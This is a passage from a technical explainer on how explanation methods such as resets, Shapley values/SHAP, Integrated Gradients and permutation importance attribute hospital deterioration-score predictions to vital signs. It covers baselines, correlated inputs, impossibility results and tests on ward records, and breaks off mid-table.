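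The three resets add up to 0.645, more than the extra 0.360 itself, because they count some parts of it more than once. Her three abnormal values, each occurring alone, would produce a total of 0.118. Another 0.197 arises only when two of them occur together, and the remaining 0.044 requires all three. Resetting an input, such as breathing rate, removes every part that involves it, so the three resets count the 0.118 once, the 0.197 twice and the 0.044 three times.

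Resetting one reading at a time can also understate a reading's importance. Suppose a tree-based model gives every patient a risk of 0.02, adds 0.28 if the breathing rate is above 24 or the pulse is above 110, and adds 0.05 for oxygen. The woman meets both conditions, so her risk is 0.35. Resetting either her breathing rate or her pulse leaves her risk unchanged, because the other reading still meets the rule. Only resetting oxygen changes it. A list computed this way would put oxygen first and leave out the two readings that account for most of her risk.

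### How Shapley values make the sum match

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, remove the double counting by changing the inputs one after another. The program starts from the typical patient, switches the inputs to the woman's values in some order, and credits each input with the rise in risk when it is switched. Since the credit depends on the order, the program averages each input's credit over all possible orders.

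| Order of switching | Breathing rate | Pulse | Extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, pulse, oxygen | 0.058 | 0.138 | 0.163 |
| Breathing rate, oxygen, pulse | 0.058 | 0.223 | 0.079 |
| Pulse, breathing rate, oxygen | 0.157 | 0.039 | 0.163 |
| Pulse, oxygen, breathing rate | 0.258 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| Oxygen, breathing rate, pulse | 0.115 | 0.223 | 0.021 |
| Oxygen, pulse, breathing rate | 0.258 | 0.080 | 0.021 |
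| Average (Shapley value) | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.085 |

Every row starts at a risk of 0.018 and ends at 0.378, so each row and the averages must add up to 0.360, apart from rounding. The table also includes the single-patient effects, which are the credits each input receives when it changes last, such as 0.258 for breathing rate. Shapley values average that figure with the smaller credits from earlier positions. In effect, they divide the risk that comes from a combination equally among the inputs that produced it. In the tree model with the either-or rule, breathing rate and pulse would receive 0.14 each and oxygen 0.05, which reverses the misleading order from the resets.

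Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values together with several other attribution methods under the name SHAP. Their general formula, for a model with M inputs, is:

Shapley value of j = sum over sets S of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

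Only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The base value plus the attributions must equal the prediction. An absent input must receive an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution stays the same or increases, regardless of the other inputs, its attribution must not fall.

The proof applies only after someone has decided what "known" and "absent" mean, and v does not show that decision. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction among patients who share the known values. To simplify the calculation, they let the program assume that the inputs are independent and fill in the absent ones from patients in general. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent, which vital signs are not. A list whose contributions add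 up correctly may therefore still be wrong.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Three inputs have 8 possible combinations, but the 31 measures in Stanford's version of the Epic index have more than two billion. Programs therefore sample some of the orders or use a shortcut for a particular type of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, a result they credit to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. A hospital that used SHAP on the log-odds of a logistic regression would get 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 for the woman, the same numbers as the short route.

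### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, a method designed for neural networks, moves all the inputs together. The program draws a straight line from a baseline patient to the real one and takes many small steps along it. At each step it measures how steeply the risk rises with each input:

attribution of j = (patient's value of j − baseline value of j) × average slope of f in j along the line

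The attributions again sum to the difference between the two predictions. For the woman, they are 0.154 for breathing rate, 0.123 for pulse and 0.082 for oxygen, which are very close to the Shapley values.

The method requires a model whose output changes smoothly. The output of a model made of decision trees is flat between jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere, and the method cannot be used for scores such as eCARTv5. The straight line also passes through patients who cannot exist, such as a version of the woman, at the halfway point, who is half on oxygen.

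| Method | Other inputs while one changes | Baseline | Breathing rate, pulse, oxygen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient × distance | Make no difference | One typical value per input | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 (log-odds) | 3.5 |
| Single-patient permutation effect | Stay at the patient's own values | Other patients' values, or one typical value | 0.258, 0.223, 0.163 | 0.645 |
| Shapley value | Take every mix of patient and baseline values | Other patients, or one typical patient | 0.151, 0.124, 0.085 | 0.360 |
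| Integrated Gradients | Move together along a line | One typical patient | 0.154, 0.123, 0.082 | 0.360 |

All four methods rank the woman's inputs in the same order. This happens with any logistic regression when the baseline is a single typical patient, because each method ranks inputs with larger terms in the sum higher. If a hospital uses such a model and shows only a ranked list, it matters little which of the four methods its vendor chose. The choice matters more if the screen shows sizes or percentages, or if the model is made of trees, as in the either-or example.

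### How the baseline changes the list

Every attribution in the example compares the woman with a baseline, a typical ward patient whose readings someone had to choose. The next table changes only that baseline and keeps the model, the woman's readings and the Shapley method the same. It assumes a typical chest-ward patient breathes 24 times a minute, has a pulse of 80 and is on oxygen. The baseline in the last row is the woman's own readings from her first alert, when she was breathing 22 times a minute, had a pulse of 96 and was already on oxygen.

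| Baseline | Baseline risk | Breathing rate | Pulse | Extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ward patient | 0.018 | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| Typical chest-ward patient | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.191 | 0 |
| Her own earlier readings | 0.107 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0 |

When she is compared with patients on the chest ward, her pulse ranks first, because fast breathing is common there and a pulse of 120 is not. Oxygen does not appear in either of the lower rows. All three lists are correct. The first row shows what sets her apart from most inpatients, and the last shows what has changed since her earlier alert.

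Sarpong and Commey name several common baselines, including the population mean, random draws from the training data, and zero for every input. Zero is harmless if the developers rescaled the inputs so that zero means average, but with raw vital signs it would mean comparing the woman with someone who has no pulse. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that studies should report them with the result.

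### Explaining a rise in risk

A clinician who saw a patient this morning already knows about the long-standing problems. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) proposed that an alert should explain the rise in risk since the clinician last looked. They used Integrated Gradients with a baseline built from the patient's own record. The baseline keeps everything up to the last look and replaces each later result with the latest value of the same test from before the look.

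In their example, a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at one o'clock, 100.2 at two and 100.9 at three. If the clinician looked at half past one, the baseline repeats the one o'clock reading from then on, giving 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Any credit for temperature then comes from the rise after half past one. The line between the baseline and the actual values is useful because the model may be more sensitive to temperature partway along it. At 102°F, a slightly higher or lower temperature may hardly affect the risk, but a line from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the model may be sensitive.

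The baseline keeps the times of the later measurements and changes only their values. If the risk rose partly because staff began to measure more often, the list does not attribute that part of the rise to any value. This avoids presenting the effects of process variables as physiology, but the attributions may not account for the whole rise.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The simulated clinician finished rounds 12 hours after admission. An alert fired if the predicted risk of dying in hospital rose by at least half, to 0.2 or more, within the next 12 hours. An intensive care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether each result chosen as an explanation showed that the patient had worsened.

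| Method | Share of top three results judged convincing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |
| Attention weights, recent results only | 0.33 | 0.23–0.43 |
| Odds ratio, recent results only | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients from the last look | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |

The method clearly beat random choice but not the odds ratio, a simple count of how often a result in a given range goes with death. In one case, the risk for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62% to 86%. The odds ratio, adjusted to favour results that had changed, picked a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. That oxygen level is normal, and Hardt and colleagues suspect it ranked high because ventilated patients often have it. Their method picked the same low urine output and two blood pressure readings. The lower (diastolic) pressure had dropped to 55 after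 hours at 72, though 55 is not alarming in itself. The raters found all three of the method's choices convincing.

These results are encouraging but limited. The raters judged whether a result was a sign of decline, not whether the model had used it. One model produced the alerts and others produced the explanations, so the paper warns that the explanations may not reflect why the alerts fired. The patients were in intensive care, where staff take measurements far more often than on a ward, and no one used the lists to make a decision.

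Later work applies the same idea to Shapley values. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains the change between consecutive predictions. It credits only newly measured inputs and uses each input's last known value as the baseline. It samples 25 orderings of the inputs, then rescales the credits so that they add up exactly to the change. On the MIMIC-III data, removing the inputs it ranked highest moved the predictions 62% more than removing those ranked highest by the best rival method. The comparison favoured DeltaSHAP, however, because the test removed an input by restoring its last known value, which is also how DeltaSHAP defines an absent input.

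A program can also explain a rise in the score by computing the attributions at both times against the same typical patient and subtracting the earlier ones from the later ones. Kim, Mun and colleagues show in *Delta-XAI* (2026) that for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, explaining a change amounts to this subtraction. The result can still differ from a list based on the last known values, because that list uses those values as its baseline instead of a typical patient.

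The woman's risk rose by 0.270 between her two alerts, from 0.107 to 0.378. With her earlier readings as the baseline, breathing rate accounts for 0.150 of the rise, pulse for 0.120 and oxygen for none. Subtracting the first alert's contributions from the second's gives 0.122 for breathing rate, 0.101 for pulse and 0.048 for oxygen. She was on oxygen both times, but it gets a share under this method because being on oxygen adds more risk when her breathing and pulse are worse. Both lists add up to the same rise, although a nurse who read the second could reasonably think that the patient's oxygen treatment had changed.

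## Why correlated inputs can make an importance ranking mislead

Many of the inputs to a deterioration score move together. A patient with a chest infection, for example, tends to breathe fast, have a fast pulse and need oxygen. Electronic records also store several versions of one measurement, such as the latest breathing rate and the highest rate of the past 24 hours. Most methods for producing a reason list change some inputs and leave the rest as they were, which can go wrong in two ways when inputs are correlated. In dilution, several inputs share the credit for the same information, so each looks less important than the information is. In extrapolation, the program runs the model on combinations of values that no patient has.

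### Dilution: one signal, several inputs

Dilution is easiest to see in a linear model, whose prediction is a sum of terms β × X, one for each input. Suppose the loss is squared error and the model's errors are independent of the inputs. When a program replaces a patient's value x with another patient's value x′, the prediction moves by β(x′ − x), and the loss rises on average by β² times the average of (x′ − x)². For two independent draws from the same distribution, that average is twice the variance. So:

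permutation importance of X = 2β²Var(X)

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves a version of this formula for models fitted by least squares and notes that Fisher and colleagues had already stated it.

An input with β = 1 and a variance of 1 therefore scores 2. If the data instead contain two identical copies of that input, and the fitted model gives each a β of 0.5, the ranking changes even though every prediction stays the same.

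| Input | Importance with one copy | Importance with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 2.00 (β = 1) | 0.50 (β = 0.5) |
| Second copy of breathing rate | not in the model | 0.50 (β = 0.5) |
| Unrelated input | 0.72 (β = 0.6) | 0.72 (β = 0.6) |

The unrelated input now ranks first. The two copies' scores add up to only 1.0, half of the original 2. Because the formula squares β, the total shrinks further with more copies. Five copies would score 0.08 each, or 0.4 in total.

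The same reversal can happen in one patient's list. In the invented logistic regression, the breathing rate of the woman with the new hip contributed 1.5 to her log-odds, her pulse 1.2 and her oxygen 0.8. Suppose the developers add the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours as a fourth input, and the refitted model divides the old weight evenly between the two rates. Her current rate of 28 is also her highest, and for simplicity a typical patient has 18 for both, so each rate now contributes 0.75. Pulse is now first on the list, followed by oxygen and then the two breathing rates, although her risk is still 0.378. A hospital that sends its rapid response team a single reason would now text "pulse" instead of "breathing rate".

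Single-patient permutation effects reverse in the same way. Resetting one of the two rates lowers her risk by 0.155, less than the 0.163 from resetting oxygen. One patient's contributions do add up on the log-odds scale, though (0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5), so this version of the problem is easier to fix.

When inputs are identical copies, any split of the weight between them with the same total predicts equally well, so the split depends on the fitting method. A penalty on squared coefficients tends to divide the weight evenly, while a penalty on their absolute size tends to keep one copy and discard the other. Tree models can hide a signal completely, as in the either-or example, where resetting the woman's breathing rate or her pulse alone changed nothing. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organs and survival after transplant, warns that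 an input can look unimportant in this way because other combinations of inputs support the same prediction.

### Extrapolation: patients who cannot exist

Blood pressure has a systolic and a diastolic value, and many records also hold the mean arterial pressure, which is roughly the diastolic value plus a third of the gap between the two. At 85/50 the mean is about 62. If a program replaces the 85 with another patient's 150 and leaves the other values alone, the record has a pressure of 150/50 with a mean of 62, although the formula gives 83. No such patient can exist, and nothing in the training data determines what risk the model should assign.

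Two models can therefore give the same predictions for every real patient but different predictions for impossible combinations of readings. Suppose model A lowers the log-odds by 0.03 for each point of systolic pressure and ignores diastolic and mean pressure. Model B lowers them by 0.06 for each point of systolic or diastolic pressure and raises them by 0.09 for each point of mean pressure. Because the mean is always a third of the systolic value plus two-thirds of the diastolic, model B's terms simplify to −0.03 per point of systolic pressure, the same as model A's. The table compares the patient at 85/50 with a typical patient at 120/75.

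| Input | Patient | Typical patient | Contribution in model A | Contribution in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 85 | 120 | +1.05 | +2.10 |
| Diastolic pressure | 50 | 75 | 0 | +1.50 |
| Mean pressure | 62 | 90 | 0 | −2.55 |
| Total | | | +1.05 | +1.05 |

A nurse reading model B's list would see a dangerously low mean pressure counted as a sign of safety. The list describes model B's arithmetic correctly, but that arithmetic makes sense only when all three values change together.

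More flexible models add a further problem, because they often predict poorly away from their training data. Hooker and Mentch (joined by Zhou for the 2021 journal version) demonstrated this with simulated data, so they knew each input's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They gave the first two inputs a correlation of 0.9 and kept the rest independent. They then fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network to 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times.

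All three models ranked the inputs correctly when the inputs were independent, but only the linear model did when two of them were correlated. The forest and the network ranked the correlated pair above the three other inputs of equal weight, and frequently above the input with a weight of 1.2. With larger samples, the error disappeared if the correlation was weak, but only shrank if it was strong, even with 5,000 cases.

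A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended on only one input, and a second input, correlated with it at 0.9, had no effect. Each tree in a forest sorts every case into a final group, or leaf, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. No training case combined a high value of one input with a low value of the other, so the prediction for such a combination came from cases where both were high or both were low, depending on the tree. Shuffling the second input created many of these combinations and changed their predictions, so the input appeared to matter.

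Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues found the same preference for correlated inputs a decade earlier, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). In their simulation, four inputs correlated at 0.9 had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and four independent inputs had weights of the same sizes. Ordinary shuffling gave the correlated inputs scores that were far too high. One cause was that the algorithm chooses a tree's first split by assessing each input alone, so it can choose an input with no effect if that input is closely correlated with one that has an effect.

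The other cause is the shuffling itself. Shuffling an input breaks its link to the outcome and also its links to all the other inputs, and either break can reduce the model's accuracy. Strobl and colleagues explain that the procedure tests whether an input is independent of the outcome and all the other inputs together, while users want to know only whether it is independent of the outcome.

Some statisticians do not consider it an error when an input scores higher because it is correlated with another. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter about random forests, calls a high score for an input with no effect of its own "not outright wrong", because there is more than one reasonable concept of importance. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* gives an example from genetics, where a marker near the important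 variant can help researchers find it. Similarly, on a ward, a fast pulse that the model barely uses might point to the same infection as the fever it does use.

Extrapolation distorts rankings much more in some models than in others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation. Ordinary shuffling again inflated the correlated pair's scores in the random forest, but in their neural network the pair's scores stayed close to those for independent inputs. Hooker and Mentch's neural network had shown the error, so the type of model is evidently not a reliable guide to how distorted a ranking will be.

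Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs to a standard set of 506 Boston housing records. It predicted prices well, with an R² of 0.92 on the test data. Ordinary shuffling ranked land zoning first, with an importance of about 220, but the figure fell to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations of inputs. SHAP, which also mixes values from different records, did no better. For a house that the model valued at $6,000, SHAP gave the local tax rate a contribution of $448,000, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was −$1 million. A random forest fitted to the same data showed little distortion. A forest averages observed prices, so it can be wrong about an unrealistic combination of inputs but cannot predict a price outside the observed range.

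A deterioration model converts every output to a risk between 0 and 1, so the risk it gives for a patient with an impossible combination of values looks like any other. A model that predicts house prices could return a negative price, which would be easy to notice.

### Shuffling only among similar patients

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among patients who are alike on the other inputs. A systolic pressure of 85 could then go only to a patient with compatible diastolic and mean pressures. To group similar patients, the method builds a grid from the cut-points that each tree has already used to split the other inputs, then shuffles values only within each cell. In their simulations, the grid used only inputs whose correlation with the shuffled input was at least 0.2.

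The new scores reflected the true weights much better, although the correlated inputs with small or zero weights still scored somewhat too high. The choice of score also changed a ranking on real data. Among 104 chemical properties used to predict whether a short protein fragment binds to its target, one measure of polarity rose from 11th to 7th, overtaking two properties that had ranked higher partly because they were correlated with influential ones.

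Conditional permutation reduces extrapolation but makes dilution worse. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that the variance in the formula becomes the variance that remains once the other inputs are known:

conditional importance of X = 2β²Var(X given the other inputs)

When two inputs are identical copies, knowing one leaves no variance in the other, so both score zero. The next table shows scores for the earlier two inputs, each with β = 0.5 and a variance of 1, assuming a joint normal distribution. The unrelated input scores 0.72 throughout.

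| Correlation between the two inputs | Each, ordinary shuffle | Each, conditional shuffle | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |

A score of zero means only that the model would perform just as well without that input if it kept all the others. A developer who wants to trim a list of 97 inputs needs to know that. But if the developer took the two zeros to mean that breathing rate does not matter and removed both copies, the model would lose its strongest signal.

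Opinions differ on whether a redundant input should score zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) requires it to, and shows that permutation importance, which has a version for single cases, can violate this requirement. An input's score need not shrink as its correlation with another input approaches 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate importance when correlations are high. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) use an adjustable threshold to move the result towards one view or the other. This is sensible for research, but a reader of the ranking also needs to know the threshold.

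Dropping an input and refitting the model has the same problem as conditional importance. If the developers remove one of two identical copies, the refitted model relies on the other and predicts just as well, so each copy again scores zero. In a linear model, the refitting score is half the conditional score, apart from small estimation errors, because both depend on the variance in the input that the other inputs don't explain. Refitting avoids impossible patients, since every model makes predictions only for real ones, but it requires fitting a new model for each input.

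Conditional permutation can use the existing deterioration model, but it also requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, and errors in that estimate carry over into the ranking. When there are many inputs, few patients are alike on all of them, so a program has to accept looser matches and may still create unrealistic patients. It is quicker to assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, but according to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for these methods, this works only for continuous inputs. That would exclude a yes-or-no input such as extra oxygen. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two ways of restricting the shuffle on the Boston data. One reduced the importance of zoning from 220 to 0.72, while the other reduced it only to 54. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), conditional permutation has performed robustly in practice, but standard t-tests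 on its scores are invalid.

For a single patient, conditioning on the other inputs changes what the list means. Resetting the woman's breathing rate from 28 to the ward's typical 18 lowered her predicted risk by 0.258. Suppose patients with a pulse of 120 who are on oxygen usually breathe about 25 times a minute. Resetting her rate to 25 lowers her predicted risk by only 0.099. The larger figure is based on a comparison with most inpatients, and the smaller one on a comparison with what staff would expect in someone already so unwell. A nurse who saw "breathing rate" fall down the list for that reason could easily conclude that it had little effect on the model's prediction.

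### Grouping inputs that belong together

A simpler remedy for dilution is to shuffle both copies together, so that each patient receives another patient's pair of values. The last column of the table shows that the importance then returns to 2.00. Hooker and Mentch recommend examining pairs jointly, preferably with refitting, and stress that the separate scores are not enough to calculate the joint importance.

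For one patient, a program can add up the contributions within a group. The woman's two breathing rates then return to the top of her list, with a combined contribution of 1.5. Grouping also resolves the blood pressure example, where Models A and B gave very different contributions to systolic, diastolic and mean pressure but the same total for "blood pressure", +1.05. CONCERN's second screen already combines inputs this way when it shows "vital sign frequency" as one factor.

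Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use an algorithm to group inputs whose values tend to rank cases in the same or the opposite order. They recommend using the same groups for everyone, because a different grouping for each person would make explanations impossible to compare. They add up the Shapley values within each group, while *groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values for the groups themselves.

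Grouping works best for inputs that are really one measurement, such as the three blood pressures. It works less well for breathing rate and extra oxygen because, although they are strongly related, a responder needs to see them separately.

### Shapley values that respect correlation

The SHAP software fills in unknown values using data from patients in general, not just those who share the known values. Aas and colleagues instead estimated the likely unknown values from the known ones. They did this in several ways, including with a normal distribution and with a method that gives more weight to training cases similar to the current one.

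In simulations with three inputs and a linear model, the standard Kernel SHAP method was less accurate than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten inputs from a skewed distribution, its average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best of the new methods and 1.181 for TreeSHAP, a version for tree models that supposedly handles some dependence.

The team then explained predictions of mortgage default from a boosted-tree model with 28 inputs, sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that the standard method ranked as the strongest reason for a low risk was ranked by the new method as the strongest reason for a high risk. A similar disagreement about a deteriorating patient would be alarming, but the example can't show which method is right, because nobody knows the customer's true Shapley values. Aas and colleagues could compute true values in their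 simulations, but only by first deciding that the correct values are those that respect correlation. Their results show that the new methods estimate those values well, but don't establish that those are the values to display.

The new approach doesn't prevent dilution either. Suppose a model uses one breathing rate input and ignores an identical copy. Anyone who knows one value also knows the other, so the prediction is the same whichever one a program reveals first. Each input therefore receives half the credit, even though the model uses only one of them.

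### Explaining the model or explaining the data

That last result is central to a long dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut in the SHAP software is right and the theory behind it is wrong. They rely on the distinction in causal research between observing a value and setting it. A doctor who observes a fast pulse has more reason to suspect fever, but typing a fast pulse into a model doesn't change the temperature field. A reason list describes the model's calculation, so on this view a program should set inputs freely and ignore how they vary together in patients. Janzing and colleagues therefore regard attempts to improve SHAP by accounting for correlation as flawed.

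The strength of this position is that an input the model does not use always receives zero credit. Suppose a hospital wants to check that its score does not use a patient's insurance status. A method that accounts for correlation could give insurance status some credit because it is associated with age or chronic illness, and the hospital would investigate a fault that did not exist.

A ranking method that ignores correlation when it sets input values gives blood pressure models A and B different importance rankings, even though both models would give any real patient the same score. A method that respects correlation uses only the models' predictions for realistic patients, so it ranks the inputs the same way for both. However, it would give diastolic and mean pressure some credit in model A, which uses neither.

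*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two kinds of Shapley value on real datasets, including an American health survey with mortality records, and concludes that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to report both by splitting the Shapley value into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from relations among the inputs.

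Other critics reject the assumptions behind the debate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values, a formula for dividing winnings among players, don't suit the purposes people want explanations for, and advises against using them outside narrow settings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that both sides leave out cause and effect among the inputs. If an infection raises a patient's temperature and the fever speeds up her pulse, a causal account would credit the temperature with some of the pulse's effect. But this approach requires a diagram of what causes what, and for a ward patient with several illnesses, that diagram may be as uncertain as the diagnosis.

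*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy" and reports results for both versions. For an alert, Janzing and colleagues have the better case, because a nurse who asks which readings pushed the score past 65 is asking about the model, and a list that includes a reading the model doesn't use would mislead her. Their approach still requires grouping inputs such as the three blood pressures, or the list may reflect arithmetic that has no clinical meaning.

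### Proofs about what attributions cannot do

Even a well-chosen attribution supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

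Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, an input's attribution alone does not guarantee a better prediction than random guessing of how the score will respond to a small change in that input. A nurse who sees that breathing rate added 0.15 to a patient's risk therefore cannot safely conclude that the score will fall if the breathing slows a little. The same 0.15 could come from a model whose score falls, rises or stays the same, because for any attribution and any behavior near the patient's value, some model in the class has both.

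If breathing rate is a score's only input, its attribution is the risk at the patient's rate of 28 minus the average risk among the comparison patients. Two models with the same risk at 28 and the same average therefore give identical attributions, even if risk climbs steadily in one and peaks at 26 and then dips in the other. When the patient's rate falls to 26, her risk goes down in the first model and up in the second, so the attribution can't show whether a lower rate would reduce her risk. Some real models have curves like this, as the heart failure model by Xu and colleagues did for past admissions. The single-patient permutation effect is outside the theorem because its values do not add up to the gap between the patient's risk and the average, but with one input it equals the attribution and has the same weakness.

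This problem would remain even if every input were independent. In a linear model, all the methods the team considered recover the model's behaviour exactly, so the problem does not affect the log-odds contributions of a logistic regression such as the Epic index. The theorem also describes the worst case among all models of a given type, and training might rarely produce such models.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could identify which way a small change in an input would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. In almost all the experiments, the two methods performed close to chance. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The experiments did not include boosted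 trees, the type of model behind eCARTv5 and CONCERN, so they are only indirect evidence about those scores.

The remedy is to change an input and rerun the model. For example, a program can lower the woman's breathing rate from 28 to 24 and read off the new risk. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would show, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten inputs. This method can also require extrapolation. A breathing rate of 24 is plausible with a pulse of 120, but a rate of 12 might not be.

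Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can simultaneously match what each model relies on, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and avoid ties. Their proof, which they also checked by computer, is short. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on breathing rate, and another run produces an equally accurate model that relies more on pulse. A ranking without ties must rank one of these inputs above the other, so if it stays the same for both models, it is wrong about one of the models.

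The proof assumes that training can produce both models, so its practical importance depends on how often this happens. Caraker and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds on 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For two inputs that are equally useful and closely correlated, the order reversed up to half the time. This happens in gradient-boosted trees because whichever input the first tree happens to use captures most of the shared signal, leaving little for the other to add in later trees. In their idealised theory, a correlation of 0.9 makes the input used first look 5.3 times as important as the other. In actual models the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Random forests grow their trees independently, so the advantage fades as the number of trees increases.

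These are global rankings, and the reversals are between nearly interchangeable inputs, so a switch between the latest and the highest breathing rate would do little harm. But a switch between breathing rate and pulse could direct a responder's attention to a different organ. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable inputs as tied. However, the average describes what such models tend to rely on, and only one of them fired the alert. A hospital that installs a retrained version of its score may therefore find different reasons beside the same patients' alerts, even if the new version is no more accurate.

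## Tests of importance rankings on hospital records

Hospital records, unlike simulations, contain no true weights to check a ranking against, but researchers can compare one ranking with another, or compare an alert's first reason with what happened to the patient next. A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane has done both with records from general wards.

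### A model that predicts the hospital's own alert

Princess Alexandra's Between the Flags protocol sets limits for each vital sign, and a reading beyond the outer limit raises a red flag. In *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built to predict whether a patient will trigger a red flag within the next 2, 4, 6 or 8 hours. They chose this target over death or transfer to intensive care partly because staff treat patients whose readings trigger an alert, and the treatment hides how dangerous those readings were.

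The team fitted the model to 75,846 admissions from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on 18,683 from the first nine months of 2019. The model's inputs were vital signs, level of consciousness, oxygen flow, age, sex and length of stay so far. For most vital signs, they also included summaries of the past 24 hours, including the lowest, highest and average values, the slope between the last two readings, and the number of readings. The model therefore had many near-copies of the same measurement, which causes dilution.

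The model averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree was trained on a sample with only one observation per admission, because sicker patients have more observations and would otherwise dominate the sample. To explain a prediction, the program averages the Shapley values from all the trees.

### From a list of inputs to a diagnosis

Brankovic and colleagues published Shapley plots for two randomly selected patients for whom the model predicted a red flag within four hours. For the first patient, the main contributor was a low breathing rate, along with oxygen saturation, extra oxygen and low systolic pressure. The team interpreted this as a risk of respiratory failure, such as that caused by excess opiates. For the second patient, the main contributors were low systolic pressure, low temperature, low heart rate and oxygenation, which the team interpreted as a sign of sepsis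 or another infection. They concluded that such plots can guide the choice of treatment.

The first interpretation is reasonable because opiates slow breathing. But the model had no medication data, and a brain injury or exhaustion after hours of laboured breathing can also slow breathing. The second interpretation is less secure because sepsis usually speeds up the heart. A slow pulse with low blood pressure and a low temperature might instead come from a heart drug or from cold. Brankovic and colleagues give no diagnosis for either patient, so readers cannot check the interpretations. A doctor might also have reached both interpretations from the vital signs alone.

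Researchers would need to study many alerts, including false ones, to justify inferring a diagnosis from an attribution. One group of doctors would establish each patient's problem from the full notes, without seeing the plots. Other doctors would name the likely problem from either the vital signs alone or the vital signs and the plot. The plot helps with diagnosis only if the doctors who have it are right more often. The study would also show what share of patients whose list starts with a low breathing rate have had too much opiate, which can't be estimated from two examples.

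### Three lists for one outcome

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues went on to compare explanation methods on the same hospital's data in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*. They produced three global rankings of the inputs that predict a red flag within eight hours, using a logistic regression explained by its coefficients, gradient-boosted trees explained with SHAP, and a neural network explained with Deep Taylor Decomposition. Deep Taylor Decomposition works back through the network's layers, dividing the output among the units that produced it until it reaches the inputs.

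| Rank | Regression coefficients | SHAP on boosted trees | Deep Taylor on a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Count of systolic pressure readings | Systolic pressure | Number of bedside events logged |
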